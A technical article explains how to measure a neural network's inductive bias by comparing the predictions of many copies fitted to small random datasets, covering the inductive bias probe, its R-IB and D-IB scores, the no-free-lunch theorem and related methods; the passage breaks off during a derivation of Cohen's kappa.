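# Measuring a Model's Inductive Bias by the Agreement of Its Extrapolations

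## Inductive bias and why small datasets reveal it

The inductive bias of a learning algorithm is its tendency to choose some functions over others that fit the same data equally well. Every system that learns from examples has one, because a finite set of examples does not determine the outputs for inputs outside the set. The bias of a simple method, such as fitting a straight line, is clear from its definition, but nobody can work out a large neural network's bias that way, so researchers have to measure it.

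One family of methods measures a network's inductive bias through extrapolation. A researcher fits the same network separately to many small datasets, records each fitted copy's predictions on the same further inputs, and looks for inputs whose predictions match or vary together. If two inputs receive the same prediction almost every time, whatever the dataset, then the network in effect treats them as equivalent. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) presents the central version of this method, called the inductive bias probe. The paper applies it to networks that predict planetary orbits, Othello moves, and walks along a short line. These networks predicted their sequences very well, and the probe was meant to test whether they had also learned the structure that generates the sequences.

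### Learning algorithms, including pretrained models

A dataset D is a collection of pairs of inputs and outputs, {(x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ)}. The outputs are also called labels. A learning algorithm is any procedure that takes a dataset and returns a prediction function m_D, which assigns an output to every possible input, including those absent from D. The subscript shows that the function depends on the dataset. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, similarly defines a learning algorithm as a map from a dataset to an estimate of the whole target function, the true relation between inputs and outputs.

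A pretrained model has already been trained, typically to predict the next item in a great many sequences. It becomes a learning algorithm when combined with a method for fitting it to a new small dataset D, a step called adaptation. In fine-tuning, training continues for a while on D, which changes the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and m_D is the network with the new weights. In prompting, the weights stay the same and the examples in D go into the text that the model processes before it answers, so m_D is the model together with that text.

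Vafa and colleagues mostly fine-tuned models, but they also ran a small prompting experiment on three commercial language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Each prompt listed 450 positions of a planet orbiting a sun and gave the strength of the gravitational force at ten of them, without labeling it as a force. The model had to fill in the other 440 values.

The bias therefore belongs to the combination of model and adaptation. Fine-tuning the same pretrained weights for longer, or wording the prompt differently, produces a different learning algorithm, which may extrapolate differently. *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) distinguishes algorithms that take only data from those that also require the user to supply a class of functions to search, such as straight lines. With the second kind, the user chooses the bias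 for each application. A pretrained network with a fixed recipe for adaptation is of the first kind. Its bias comes from the architecture, the pretraining and the recipe, and is not explicitly specified.

### Three points and a fourth

Suppose D contains the pairs (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 4). One rule that fits them exactly is doubling, y = 2^(x−1). Another is y = (x² − x + 2)/2, under which the gap between successive outputs grows by one each time. At x = 4, the doubling rule gives 8 and the quadratic gives 7.

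Nothing in D favours either answer, and other answers are possible too. Adding a multiple of (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) to the quadratic leaves the three fitted outputs unchanged and can make the fourth any number. A learning algorithm still has to return something at x = 4, and the choice comes from the algorithm. Error on the three labelled points cannot distinguish an algorithm that answers 7 from one that answers 8, since both fit those points perfectly. The difference shows up in their extrapolations, meaning their predictions on inputs that the dataset did not label.

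### The no-free-lunch theorem

One might hope that some general principle of good learning would pick the fourth output without any assumption about where the data came from. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved that no such principle exists, in a precise sense. The theorem concerns off-training-set error, which counts mistakes only on inputs that the training set leaves out. Take a finite set of inputs, a finite set of outputs, and every possible target function f from the one to the other. Write C for the off-training-set error and m for the number of training examples. In the form that Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, gives, the sum

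Σ_f P(C | f, m)

is the same for every learning algorithm. Put differently, if all target functions are equally likely, every algorithm has the same expected error on unseen inputs. With two possible outputs that error is exactly 1/2, the rate of a coin toss.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate this with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, which makes eight kinds. Each kind is either tasty or not, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible target functions. Suppose the learner has the labels of six kinds. The remaining two can be labelled in four ways. Whatever an algorithm predicts for them, it is right about both under one labelling, wrong about both under another, and right about one under the other two, so its average error is 1/2. This holds however the algorithm arrived at its predictions, so a method that continues the pattern in the six labels does no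 better on average than one that inverts it.

The theorem holds for zero-one loss, which scores a prediction as right or wrong, and for other losses with the same symmetry. It fails for squared error, as Wolpert noted in a 1995 working paper. For example, if the outputs are 0 and 1, a constant guess of one half has a squared error of 1/4 on every unseen input, while a guess of 0 or 1 averages 1/2 over the possible targets. The theorem also requires that the training labels carry no information about the target's values on unseen inputs.

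Researchers dispute how much follows from this. Wolpert's best-known illustration concerns cross-validation, the standard practice of testing several methods on held-back data and keeping the best. He showed that keeping the worst does better on "as many" targets, loosely speaking, as keeping the best. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object to the uniform average behind such claims. If every labelling of the unseen cases is equally likely, we can't learn anything about the next case from any number of examples, so the average already assumes that learning is impossible. Wolpert replies, in effect, that the theorem is not an argument for the uniform distribution. An algorithm's performance depends on how well it is aligned with the problems it is used on, and he puts the burden of showing that alignment on whoever uses the algorithm, while Sterkenburg and Grünwald put the burden on whoever postulates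 a distribution over problems.

Their objection to the slogan "all algorithms are equivalent" seems right. But measuring a bias does not require settling who must justify it, and a weaker claim still holds, that any algorithm that takes only data does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well. This claim needs no average over targets. The theorem implies that data alone never determine the labels of unlabelled inputs, and that success on those inputs depends on whether the learner's bias suits the problem. It does not imply that all methods work equally well on the problems people have, or that a bias is a defect. Vafa and colleagues conclude that every learning algorithm is better for some collection of functions, namely those it tends to return when it extrapolates from limited data, and that one can try to find out which functions those are.

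### Why small datasets, and why many

The oatmeal example also shows why the datasets have to be small. Labelling three kinds leaves 32 of the 256 functions possible, labelling six leaves four, and labelling all eight leaves only one, which every algorithm that fits its data must return. As labels accumulate, algorithms with quite different biases return increasingly similar functions, until their predictions no longer show that their biases differ.

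Small here means small relative to the number of inputs. For walks on a line, Vafa and colleagues used 100 examples per dataset and drew the extrapolation inputs from a pool of 100,000 sequences. But a dataset can also be too small. When they cut the number of Othello examples from 500 to 10, all five types of network they tested became much more likely to give different boards the same prediction. A network fitted to only ten labels may return something close to a constant, which reveals little about how it sorts its inputs.

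A single fit is not enough either, because it shows only one function, and a bias is a tendency across datasets. If an algorithm is given the earlier pairs (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 4) and answers 7 at x = 4, it may have fitted a quadratic, it may have added 3 to the last label, or it may answer 7 whatever the data. A second dataset separates these possibilities: for (1, 1), (2, 3), (3, 9), the quadratic gives 19, adding 3 gives 12, and the constant is still 7. Two datasets happen to be enough here because there are only three possibilities. For a neural network there are too many to list, and Vafa and colleagues used 100 datasets, fine-tuning a separate copy of the network on each.

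Comparing many fits can also reveal which inputs have related predictions. In a single fit with outputs 0 and 1, two inputs may both receive a 1 without being related. If their predictions match in 97 fits out of 100 while the labels in the datasets change at random, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. The comparison requires every fitted copy to make predictions on the same held-out inputs, which the small datasets did not label, but it does not require correct answers for those inputs.

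### State and the postulated world model

To say what a bias is toward, an analyst needs a hypothesis to compare it with. The simplest hypothesis in the work of Vafa and colleagues describes a walker on a line of five positions. It starts at position 1 and at each step moves left, moves right or stays put. It cannot move left from position 1 or right from position 5. An input is a sequence of these moves, and the network never receives the position.

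The position is the state, a summary of the input that is assumed to contain everything relevant to the output. "Right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" are different inputs that both leave the walker at position 2. A postulated world model is a mapping φ from inputs to states, here from sequences of moves to positions. A dataset is consistent with the world model if its outputs depend only on the state, so that y = g(φ(x)) for some function g.

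There are 13 legal sequences of three moves, which can be labelled with 0 or 1 in 2¹³ = 8,192 ways. The sequences end at only four different positions, so only 2⁴ = 16 of these labellings give the same label to sequences that end at the same position. A learner biased toward the walker's position would return functions from these 16, even though its data are compatible with many others.

A small dataset might contain three labelled sequences: "right, right, left" with output 1, and "right, right, right" and "stay, stay, stay" both with output 0. The rules "1 at position 2, otherwise 0" and "1 if the last move was left, otherwise 0" both fit. The held-out sequence "right, stay, stay" separates them. It ends at position 2 and its last move was not left, so the position rule outputs 1 and the last-move rule outputs 0. Only the output 1 is consistent with the postulated state.

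The input "right, right, stay" ends at position 3, which has no label in the dataset, and the world model permits either output there. Vafa and colleagues therefore check whether inputs in the same state receive the same prediction and whether different states can receive different ones, rather than scoring the extrapolations for accuracy.

The analyst postulates the world model, and the network may follow a different one. A poor match shows that the bias is not toward this particular state, but does not by itself identify what the bias is toward. Vafa and colleagues list the need to specify a world model in advance among their method's limitations.

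### Other ways to study bias

A more common approach is to train a simple predictor, often a linear one, to recover the state from the network's intermediate activations. Success shows that the information is present, but several descriptions of the state may be recoverable at once, and the test does not show which of them the network uses when it adapts. *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (Immer, Torroba Hennigen et al., 2022) acknowledges that this kind of test has led to paradoxical results and proposes using it instead to measure how much inductive bias the network's representations provide for a given task.

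Inductive bias can also be measured in bits. In *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias*, Boopathy, Yue and colleagues (2024) draw functions at random from a chosen space and take the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that one of them reaches a given test error. If one function in 1,024 does, the task requires ten bits. They stress that the figure depends heavily on the chosen space. Two learners with the same test error also get the same number of bits, even if they return quite different functions.

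A third approach studies the training process. Procedures such as stopping training early push a network toward certain solutions, as if its objective contained an extra penalty, which theorists call an implicit regulariser. In *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026) assume that the final weights θ minimise the training loss L plus an unknown penalty R. At such a minimum, −∇L(θ) = ∇R(θ), so they can compute −∇L(θ) and fit the penalty to it. The analyst has to choose the family of penalties beforehand, for example λ‖θ‖² with λ unknown. The fitted penalty describes the bias as a preference among weights, and it takes further work to determine which inputs the network treats alike.

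## Which predictions are compared: three kinds of agreement

The predictions of many fitted copies on the same held-out inputs form a table, with one row for each copy, fitted to one dataset, and one column for each input. The table below is an invented example for the walker on a line, with four datasets and four held-out sequences of moves.

| Dataset | right, stay, stay (position 2) | stay, right, stay (position 2) | right, right, stay (position 3) | stay, stay, stay (position 1) |
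|---|---|---|---|---|
| D₁ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D₃ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D₄ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Comparing rows gives same-input agreement, which is how alike the predictions for one input are across datasets. The rows for D₁ and D₃ match on two of the four inputs, and those for D₁ and D₂ match on one. Comparing columns gives pairwise agreement, which is how often two inputs get the same prediction as the dataset varies. The first two columns match in all four rows, while the first and third match in two. Vafa and colleagues illustrate their probe with a grid of this form, placing inputs that share a state side by side. If the learner bases its predictions on the state, each row splits into blocks of equal values.

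A third comparison needs a different table, in which the dataset is fixed and each row belongs to a different learner. The learners may differ in architecture or only in their random seed, the number that determines the initial weights and other random choices in training. Agreement between these rows measures how similarly different learners extrapolate from the same data.

### Same-input agreement

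Suppose the predictions are numbers. Let μ(x) be the average of m_D(x) over the dataset distribution, and let δ_D(x) be whatever remains for a particular dataset:

m_D(x) = μ(x) + δ_D(x)

In the walker example, a network might tend to give higher outputs to sequences with many moves to the right, whatever the labels in D are. This tendency is part of μ, while the network's response to those labels is part of δ, along with any noise from training.

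Now draw two datasets D and D′ independently, and correlate their rows across the held-out inputs. The covariance of the rows has four terms:

Cov(m_D, m_D′) = Var(μ) + Cov(μ, δ_D′) + Cov(δ_D, μ) + Cov(δ_D, δ_D′)

If the deviations are independent across datasets and unrelated to μ, the last three terms are zero. The variance of each row is Var(μ) + Var(δ), assuming that the deviations are equally large for every dataset. Dividing the covariance by this variance gives

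Corr(m_D, m_D′) = Var(μ) / (Var(μ) + Var(δ))

With Var(μ) = 0.6 and Var(δ) = 0.4, the correlation is 0.6. If the variance of the deviations doubled to 0.8, the correlation would fall to 0.6/1.4, or about 0.43. Statisticians call this ratio an intraclass correlation and commonly use it to describe how strongly siblings resemble each other in a trait. Here it describes how strongly the predictions for one input resemble each other.

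In an actual table the last three terms are zero only on average, so the correlation varies between pairs of rows. The variation can be large even with thousands of inputs. If a learner follows the walker's position exactly, all its held-out sequences provide only five independent predictions, one for each position. Two rows can then resemble each other by chance, so a researcher has to average over many pairs.

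A more serious problem is that a high correlation may come from the data rather than from the learner. Suppose every dataset contains examples of the same task, with outputs from a single function f. Any learner that recovers part of f will recover roughly the same part from each dataset, and this part becomes part of μ.

Two imaginary learners, A and B, are trained on such datasets. Learner A ignores the labels and has a fixed preference among inputs, with variance 0.6. Learner B has no fixed preference, but the part of f that it recovers also has variance 0.6. If both have deviations with variance 0.4, both have a row correlation of 0.6. Suppose each dataset instead has its own task, drawn independently from tasks whose outputs average zero at every input. Learner A still has a correlation of 0.6. What learner B recovers now changes from dataset to dataset, so it is part of δ instead of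 μ, and B's correlation drops to zero.

Using one task distorts the columns too. If every dataset assigns 1 to position 2 and 0 to the other positions, a learner that tracks the position perfectly will output 0 at both position 1 and position 3 in every row. The columns for those two positions will be identical, as if the learner could not tell them apart. Vafa and colleagues avoid this in their experiments with binary outputs by choosing 0 or 1 at random for each state.

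### Why random labels leave only pairwise agreement

Random labels remove the trap, but they can also remove same-input agreement altogether. Let D̄ be the dataset D with every 0 changed to a 1 and every 1 to a 0. If each state receives either label with probability 1/2, then D and D̄ are equally likely. Suppose also that the learner treats a label and its opposite alike, so that reversing all the labels reverses all the predictions:

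m_D̄(x) = 1 − m_D(x)

The possible datasets then come in pairs. The two datasets in each pair are equally likely, and one leads to the prediction 1 for x while the other leads to 0. The average prediction μ(x) is therefore 1/2 for every input, so Var(μ) and the expected correlation between rows are both zero. Two independent rows match on any given input with probability 1/2.

This result is the same for any learner's bias. A learner that follows the walker's position and a learner that follows only the last move both have a same-input agreement of 1/2, so comparing rows cannot distinguish them.

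Comparing columns still works when the labels flip, because flipping doesn't change whether two predictions match. Predictions of 1 and 1 for two inputs become 0 and 0, and predictions of 1 and 0 become 0 and 1, so the flips do not cancel out. In the notation above, μ(x) is constant within a column, and only δ can make two columns vary together. A bias toward a state concerns which inputs respond to the data in the same way, so it shows up when we compare columns. Comparing rows instead shows what a learner predicts regardless of the data. Vafa and colleagues measure the agreement between columns with two scores, R-IB for inputs in the same state and D-IB for inputs in different states.

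A real network may not be perfectly symmetric, since pretraining may bias it towards one output. If it predicts 1 for an input with probability p, two independent rows match on that input with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 1/2 when p = 1/2 but 0.82 when p = 0.9. Same-input agreement is therefore still worth computing, because a value well above 1/2 shows that the network is biased towards one output regardless of the labels. This bias also makes unrelated columns match more often.

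### Scoring extrapolations against a named rule

An older way to study inductive bias compares a learner's predictions with candidate rules rather than with each other. The analyst writes down two or more rules that fit the training data equally well but differ on held-out inputs, and counts how often the learner follows each one.

Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020), in *What they do when in doubt*, applied this method to networks that turn one sequence into another. They often trained the networks on a single example. In one task, the input was the letter a repeated l times and the output was the letter b repeated 2l times. A network trained on l = 10 could have learned "add 10", "double" or "always output 20". These rules give different outputs for inputs of other lengths, from 7 to 13. The researchers trained each network 100 times with different seeds and calculated the fraction of perfect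 agreement, the share of runs that follow a given rule on every held-out input.

Transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, always produced the memorized output in this task. Convolutional networks, which process a sequence through a sliding window, did too. LSTMs, which read a sequence one item at a time, could learn either rule from a single example, and which rule they preferred depended on the example's length l. The simpler of the two LSTM versions followed the addition rule in 95% of runs with l = 10 and the doubling rule in 94% with l = 20.

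In another task, each training input had nine letters, such as "aaaabaaaa", and the correct output was the middle letter. This was also the fifth letter, so the networks could learn either rule. On inputs of other lengths, 69% of the transformer runs always gave the middle letter and none always gave the fifth, whereas every convolutional run gave the fifth.

Perfect agreement is a demanding criterion, and sometimes no run meets it for any rule. Kharitonov and Chaabouni therefore added a finer score, the description length. They continued the training data according to a candidate rule C and measured how surprising the learner found each new output. Leaving out a constant, the score is

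L(C) = −Σₜ log pₜ₋₁(C(xₜ) | xₜ)

where pₜ₋₁ is the probability that the learner assigns to the output after training on everything before it. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and an output with probability 1/2 costs about 0.69 nats. The learner is biased toward the rule with the lower total. In a task that set counting against memorization, the simpler LSTM followed neither rule perfectly in any run when its training example had ten letters. Its description lengths were 48.67 nats for memorization and 88.27 for counting, so it did lean toward memorization. The score still ranks only the rules that the analyst has thought to include.

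Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2022), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, named two styles of generalization instead of two specific functions. A rule-based learner uses as few features as it needs to separate the categories. An exemplar-based learner compares a new item with the training examples on all their features. Their design comes from experiments in cognitive psychology and can be explained with coloured shapes. Green objects are called "dax" and purple objects "fep", and shape is irrelevant. The test item is always a green circle, which never appears in training. There are three training conditions:

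- In cue conflict, the learner sees a green diamond labelled "dax" and a purple circle labelled "fep". Colour and shape predict the label equally well, so the answer shows which feature the learner prefers.
- In zero shot, the learner sees a green diamond labelled "dax" and a purple diamond labelled "fep". Circles are new. Both styles lead to "dax", because colour is the only feature that the test item shares with a training example.
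- In partial exposure, the learner sees the same two diamonds and also a purple circle labelled "fep". A rule-based learner has now seen both shapes called "fep", so it ignores shape and answers "dax". For an exemplar-based learner, the green circle resembles the green diamond in colour and the purple circle in shape, which leaves it undecided.

Dasgupta and colleagues compute two numbers from these conditions. Feature-level bias is the accuracy under cue conflict, counting "dax" as correct, minus 0.5. Exemplar bias is the accuracy under zero shot minus the accuracy under partial exposure. It measures how much the extra example lowers accuracy, even though that example is consistent with the colour rule.

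They first tested the second measure on points in a plane, using methods whose style they knew. A linear classifier, which can only draw a straight boundary, had an exemplar bias of zero. A Gaussian process, which here predicts from similarity to the training points, had a high one. Small neural networks were in between, and widening them raised the bias.

Next they trained an LSTM to classify film reviews as positive or negative, with the presence of the word "film" as the irrelevant feature. When "film" was absent from the training reviews, the network classified 84% of the test reviews correctly. When "film" appeared in training, but only in reviews with the opposite sentiment, accuracy fell to 30.1%. The exemplar bias was therefore 0.54. Accuracy under cue conflict was 19.7%, so the word was also easier for the network to learn than the sentiment.

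Image networks trained on photographs of celebrities showed the same tendency. Across six pairs of features, partial exposure never gave significantly better results than zero shot. Accuracy was lower with partial exposure even after Dasgupta and colleagues allowed for some features being easier to learn. For one network trained to tell men from women, removing the photographs of blond women from the training set raised accuracy on blond men from about 60% to about 75%.

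The correlation between the two features in the training data, which is 0.58 under partial exposure, does not alone explain the drop in accuracy. When Dasgupta and colleagues mixed the feature combinations in other proportions with the same correlation, accuracy was much higher, close to the zero-shot level.

Whether a model generalizes by rule or by exemplar can also depend on how it is adapted. *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights* (2022) reports a partial-exposure test of transformers on synthetic data. The transformers generalized entirely by rule from information in their weights, and entirely by exemplar from examples in the prompt. Pretraining on sequences that required rules overcame the exemplar bias in prompting. A result from fine-tuning may therefore not carry over to prompting.

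Scoring against named rules shows which output the learner chooses and by what rule, whereas pairwise agreement shows only which inputs the learner gives the same output. But scoring requires a list of candidate rules, and there can be many. On a line of 30 positions, more than a billion rules with binary outputs depend only on the walker's state, and a small dataset is usually consistent with several of them. Pairwise agreement tests what these rules have in common, that inputs in the same state receive the same output, without requiring the analyst to list them or decide which one is correct.

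### Agreement between seeds and architectures

Kharitonov and Chaabouni kept the training data fixed and varied the seed, so their fraction of perfect agreement also indicates how similar the runs are. If 95 runs out of 100 follow the same rule, the choice of rule hardly depends on the seed. Learners can also agree without following any rule that has been named, and researchers can measure this agreement by comparing the learners' predictions directly.

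Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, did so for image networks of that time. They trained more than 2,000 models, using 17 approaches, to predict properties such as an object's size or position. To compare errors, they withheld the upper range of one property from training and tested the models on it. For example, a model might be trained on small and medium-sized objects and tested on large ones.

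The models made similar mistakes. On three of the four image collections, the predictions of any two models for the unseen values had a correlation of at least 0.57, but their correlation with the true values was −0.48 or lower. On the fourth, a collection of celebrity faces, some models' predictions had a weak positive correlation with the true values. In most cases, the similarity was highest between models with the same architecture and different seeds, which suggests that architecture influences the predictions.

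Schott and colleagues also found out what the mistakes had in common. For each prediction they computed the ratio

r = |prediction − training mean| / |true value − training mean|

A ratio below 1 means the prediction lies closer to the training mean than the true value does. Suppose the sizes in training average 2.5, the test object has size 6, and the model predicts 3.2. The ratio is 0.7/3.5 = 0.2. Most of the ratios were below 1, so the models' predictions tended to shift toward values in the training data.

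All the models for a given collection learned from the same images, so the data contributed to their agreement, as in the trap with a shared task. The data determine the training mean, but nothing in the training images requires predictions to move toward it, so that tendency comes from the learners.

Agreement of this kind matters because engineers often train several copies of a network with different seeds, called an ensemble, and treat disagreement among the copies as a warning that their predictions are unreliable. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, September 2026) gives an example in which this warning fails. The target was g(r) = r⁻², where r is a point's distance from the origin. At distances outside the training range, an ensemble of ordinary networks had an error of 2.42, but the copies differed from each other by only about 0.2, a disagreement-to-error ratio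 of 0.09.

The reason is that these networks are built from ReLUs, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged. Such a network computes a function made of linear pieces, so beyond the last bend it continues in a straight line. Suppose a network has learned y = x² on inputs from −3 to 3. The curve has a slope of 6 at the right edge, so the network continues roughly along y = 6x − 9. At x = 6 it predicts about 27, while the true value is 36. Copies with other seeds have learned the same curve up to the same edge, so they continue in much the same direction.

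Rocha and colleagues also tested an ensemble that computes the distance r exactly and learns only how the output depends on it. Its error was 0.046 at unseen angles, where the distances were familiar, but 4.88 at unseen distances, about twice that of the ordinary networks. Disagreement among its members was still not a reliable sign of error.

Rocha and colleagues limit the account of straight-line extrapolation to networks with unbounded numerical outputs and no normalization (a step that keeps a network's internal values within a fixed range). The outputs of networks with normalization or high-dimensional inputs often drift toward a constant instead, which fits what Schott and colleagues observed in images. The paper also claims more broadly that a model generalizes beyond its training data only if it computes exactly the mechanism that generated the data. It presents this as an argument,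 not a theorem, but the ensemble result does not depend on it.

Extending a straight line is sometimes correct. If the target is y = |x| and the training inputs lie on both sides of zero, a ReLU network recovers the function and extrapolates with almost no error, however far the test input is from the data. An ensemble of such networks would agree about |x|, as the ensemble for r⁻² did about its target, but here the predictions would be right. The agreement is evidence that the networks share a bias toward straight continuations, but we have to know the target to tell whether that bias leads to correct predictions.

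## Two scores for discrete states: same state, same prediction; different state, different prediction

Vafa and colleagues use two scores, R-IB and D-IB, to compare the columns of the prediction table. The scores apply when the outputs are 0 or 1 and the number of states is finite, as for the walker on a line. Continuous outputs, such as forces, need a different measure.

R-IB is the inductive bias toward respecting state, the probability that two inputs in the same state receive the same prediction:

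R-IB = P(m_D(X) = m_D(X′) | φ(X) = φ(X′))

D-IB is the inductive bias toward distinguishing state, the probability that two inputs in different states receive different predictions:

D-IB = 1 − P(m_D(X) = m_D(X′) | φ(X) ≠ φ(X′))

Both the dataset D and the two held-out inputs X and X′ are random.

A learner has a low R-IB if it makes different predictions for sequences in the same state, for example by treating two sequences that end at position 2 differently because their last moves differ. It has a low D-IB if it makes the same predictions for different states. Neither score is enough alone, since a learner that always answers 1 has a high R-IB but doesn't distinguish any states. Vafa and colleagues compare the two scores to precision, the share of a classifier's positive answers that are correct, and recall, the share of actual positives it finds.

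The scores depend only on whether two states are equal, so how the analyst writes the states down doesn't affect them. It can affect tests that try to recover the state from a network's activations. In Othello, the results of these tests have differed depending on whether the analyst recorded the colour of each piece or inverted the board according to whose turn it was.

### The procedure

For the walker, the steps are as follows:

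1. Toss a fair coin for each position to choose its label, 0 or 1.
2. Draw 100 sequences at random and give each the label of its final position. This makes one small dataset.
3. Repeat the first two steps, with new coin tosses, to make 100 datasets.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the pretrained network on each dataset.
5. Draw 2,000 held-out sequences and record every copy's prediction for each of them, which gives a table of 100 rows and 2,000 columns.
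6. For pairs of columns in the same state, compute the average share of rows that match. For pairs in different states, compute the average share of rows that differ.

The 2,000 columns form almost two million pairs. With five positions, about a fifth of these pairs share a position.

### Four inputs in two states

A smaller case shows what scores to expect. Let a₁ and a₂ be two held-out sequences that end at position A, and b₁ and b₂ two that end at position B. There are four ways to label the two positions, all equally likely. Suppose that every dataset contains at least one labelled example of each position. A learner that follows the state then makes these predictions:

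| Label of A | Label of B | a₁, a₂, b₁, b₂ | Same-state pairs that match | Different-state pairs that differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 4 |
| 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 2 of 2 | 4 of 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2 of 2 | 4 of 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 4 |

Suppose a learner sets its prediction for each state by a fair coin flip. Its predictions always match for same-state pairs, but they differ for only half of different-state pairs on average, because two fair coin flips match half the time. This is the best average a state-based learner can achieve.

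A learner that always predicts 1 also gives matching predictions for every same-state pair, but its predictions never differ for different-state pairs. A third learner makes each prediction by coin toss, so its predictions match half the time, whether or not the states do. By the second formula, its D-IB is 0.5, the same as that of the learner that follows the state perfectly.

### Rescaling the scores

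The scores Vafa and colleagues publish are not these raw probabilities. On the line with five positions, one untrained network has an R-IB of 0.244, which is too low. Each position accounts for hundreds of the held-out inputs, and if a share p of them receives the prediction 1, pairs match at a rate of about p² + (1 − p)², which is never below 1/2. One pretrained network has a D-IB of 0.921, which is too high. In any row, at most about half of all pairs can receive different predictions, and about 79% of the pairs are in different states, so the raw D-IB cannot exceed roughly 0.5/0.79, or 0.63.

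Write A_same for the average agreement of same-state pairs and A_diff for that of different-state pairs. A rescaling that fits the published tables is

R-IB = 2A_same − 1

D-IB = 2(1 − A_diff)

From here on, R-IB and D-IB refer to these rescaled scores. The three learners come out as follows:

| Learner | A_same | A_diff | R-IB | D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the state | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
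| Always answers 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

The formulas are inferred from the tables, because the paper describes the rescaling only in words, and anyone who reuses the scores should check the formulas against the paper's released code. The published numbers fit the caption of the main table, which defines 1 as perfect performance and 0 as equivalent to a noninformative model. An appendix instead defines 0 as perfect accuracy and 1 as random guessing, although the same sentence adds that large values indicate a stronger bias toward the state. The appendix may have reversed the scale because it calls the averages a "predictive loss", and 0 would be the best value for a loss.

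The caption needs careful reading because "noninformative" means something different for each score. A learner that guesses by coin toss has an R-IB of 0, while one that always gives the same answer has a D-IB of 0. The coin-tossing learner has a D-IB of 1, as high as a perfect learner's. Rescaling D-IB alone can't separate these two because their raw values are equal.

The two scores together can. If a learner's agreement does not depend on state, then A_same = A_diff and the formulas give R-IB + D-IB = 1. More generally,

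R-IB + D-IB − 1 = 2(A_same − A_diff)

An untrained transformer's published scores on the five-position line are 0.268 and 0.742, which add up to 1.01. A sum near 1 is about what one would expect from a network that starts from random weights and trains on only 100 examples, so it also supports the proposed rescaling.

Assigning the labels by coin toss also adds noise. With five equally common positions, the share of position pairs with different labels ranges from 0 to 0.6 across labellings, with a standard deviation of 0.16. Over 100 datasets, a perfect learner's D-IB therefore has a standard error of about 0.03 and can come out slightly above 1.

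### A learner that favours one answer

Suppose a learner ignores the state but predicts the value 1 for 80% of datasets, independently at each input. Its predictions at two different inputs match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. This is their chance agreement, which is how often two predictions would match if they varied independently across datasets.

The learner's R-IB is 2 × 0.68 − 1 = 0.36, and its D-IB is 2 × 0.32 = 0.64. The two scores sum to 1, which shows that the learner has not picked up the state at all. A reader who looked at each score separately could conclude that it partly had.

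Vafa and colleagues also summarise the two scores in a ratio, R-IB/(1 − D-IB). For this learner it is 0.36/0.36 = 1, and it equals 1 for any learner whose agreement is the same in both groups, if the denominator is not zero. But the ratio is unstable when D-IB is close to 1, because raising D-IB from 0.98 to 0.99 halves the denominator and so doubles the ratio.

Neither the sum nor the ratio detects every learner that ignores its data. For example, a learner might always answer 1 at position A and 0 at position B, whatever the labels in the dataset. Its same-state pairs always match and its different-state pairs always differ, so its R-IB is 1 and its D-IB is 2, higher than the perfect learner's. It distinguishes the two states but never extrapolates from a label to other inputs in the same state. To exclude such learners, we must separate fixed preferences from responses to the data.

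### Agreement as covariance plus a product of means

The separation is easiest to see if we code the answers as +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0. Let s and t be the predictions for two inputs. Their product st is +1 when they match and −1 when they differ. If they match with probability A, then

E[st] = A − (1 − A) = 2A − 1

The covariance of s and t is E[st] − E[s]E[t], so

2A − 1 = Cov(s, t) + E[s]E[t]

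Twice the agreement, minus one, equals the covariance plus the product of the means. The covariance reflects how the learner responds to the data, and the product of the means reflects its fixed preferences.

R-IB is the average of this sum over same-state pairs, and D-IB is 1 minus its average over different-state pairs. For the learner that answers 1 in 80% of datasets, each mean is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The product of two means is 0.36 and the covariance is zero, so its R-IB comes entirely from its preference for one answer. For the learner with fixed answers at A and B, every covariance is also zero. The learner that follows the state has means of zero and a covariance of 1 for same-state pairs and 0 for different-state pairs.

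If a learner treats a label and its opposite alike, every mean is zero, and R-IB is the average correlation between inputs in the same state. Otherwise, the product of the means distorts both scores.

### Correcting for chance with Cohen's kappa

A standard remedy is Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960 for two judges who sort the same items into categories. *A Re-analysis of Repeatability and Reproducibility in the Ames-USDOE-FBI Study* (2022), which examines the consistency of forensic examiners, explains his reasoning. Some matches between judges are happenstance, so the observed agreement overstates how far they really agree. Cohen therefore subtracted the chance agreement C and divided by the largest excess that is possible:

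κ = (A − C)/(1 − C)

Here two held-out inputs replace the judges, and the datasets replace the items. If the learner predicts 1 for the first input with probability p and for the second with probability q, then C = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

Suppose that in 100 datasets two inputs both receive a 1 in 70, both receive a 0 in 10, and differ in 20, ten each way. The agreement is 0.8. Each input receives a 1 in 80 datasets, so C is 0.68, and κ is 0.12/0.32, or about 0.38. Agreement of 0.8 would give κ = 0.6 if the learner had answered 1 only half the time. In the +1 and −1 coding, kappa is

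κ = Cov(s, t)/(1 − E[s]E[t])

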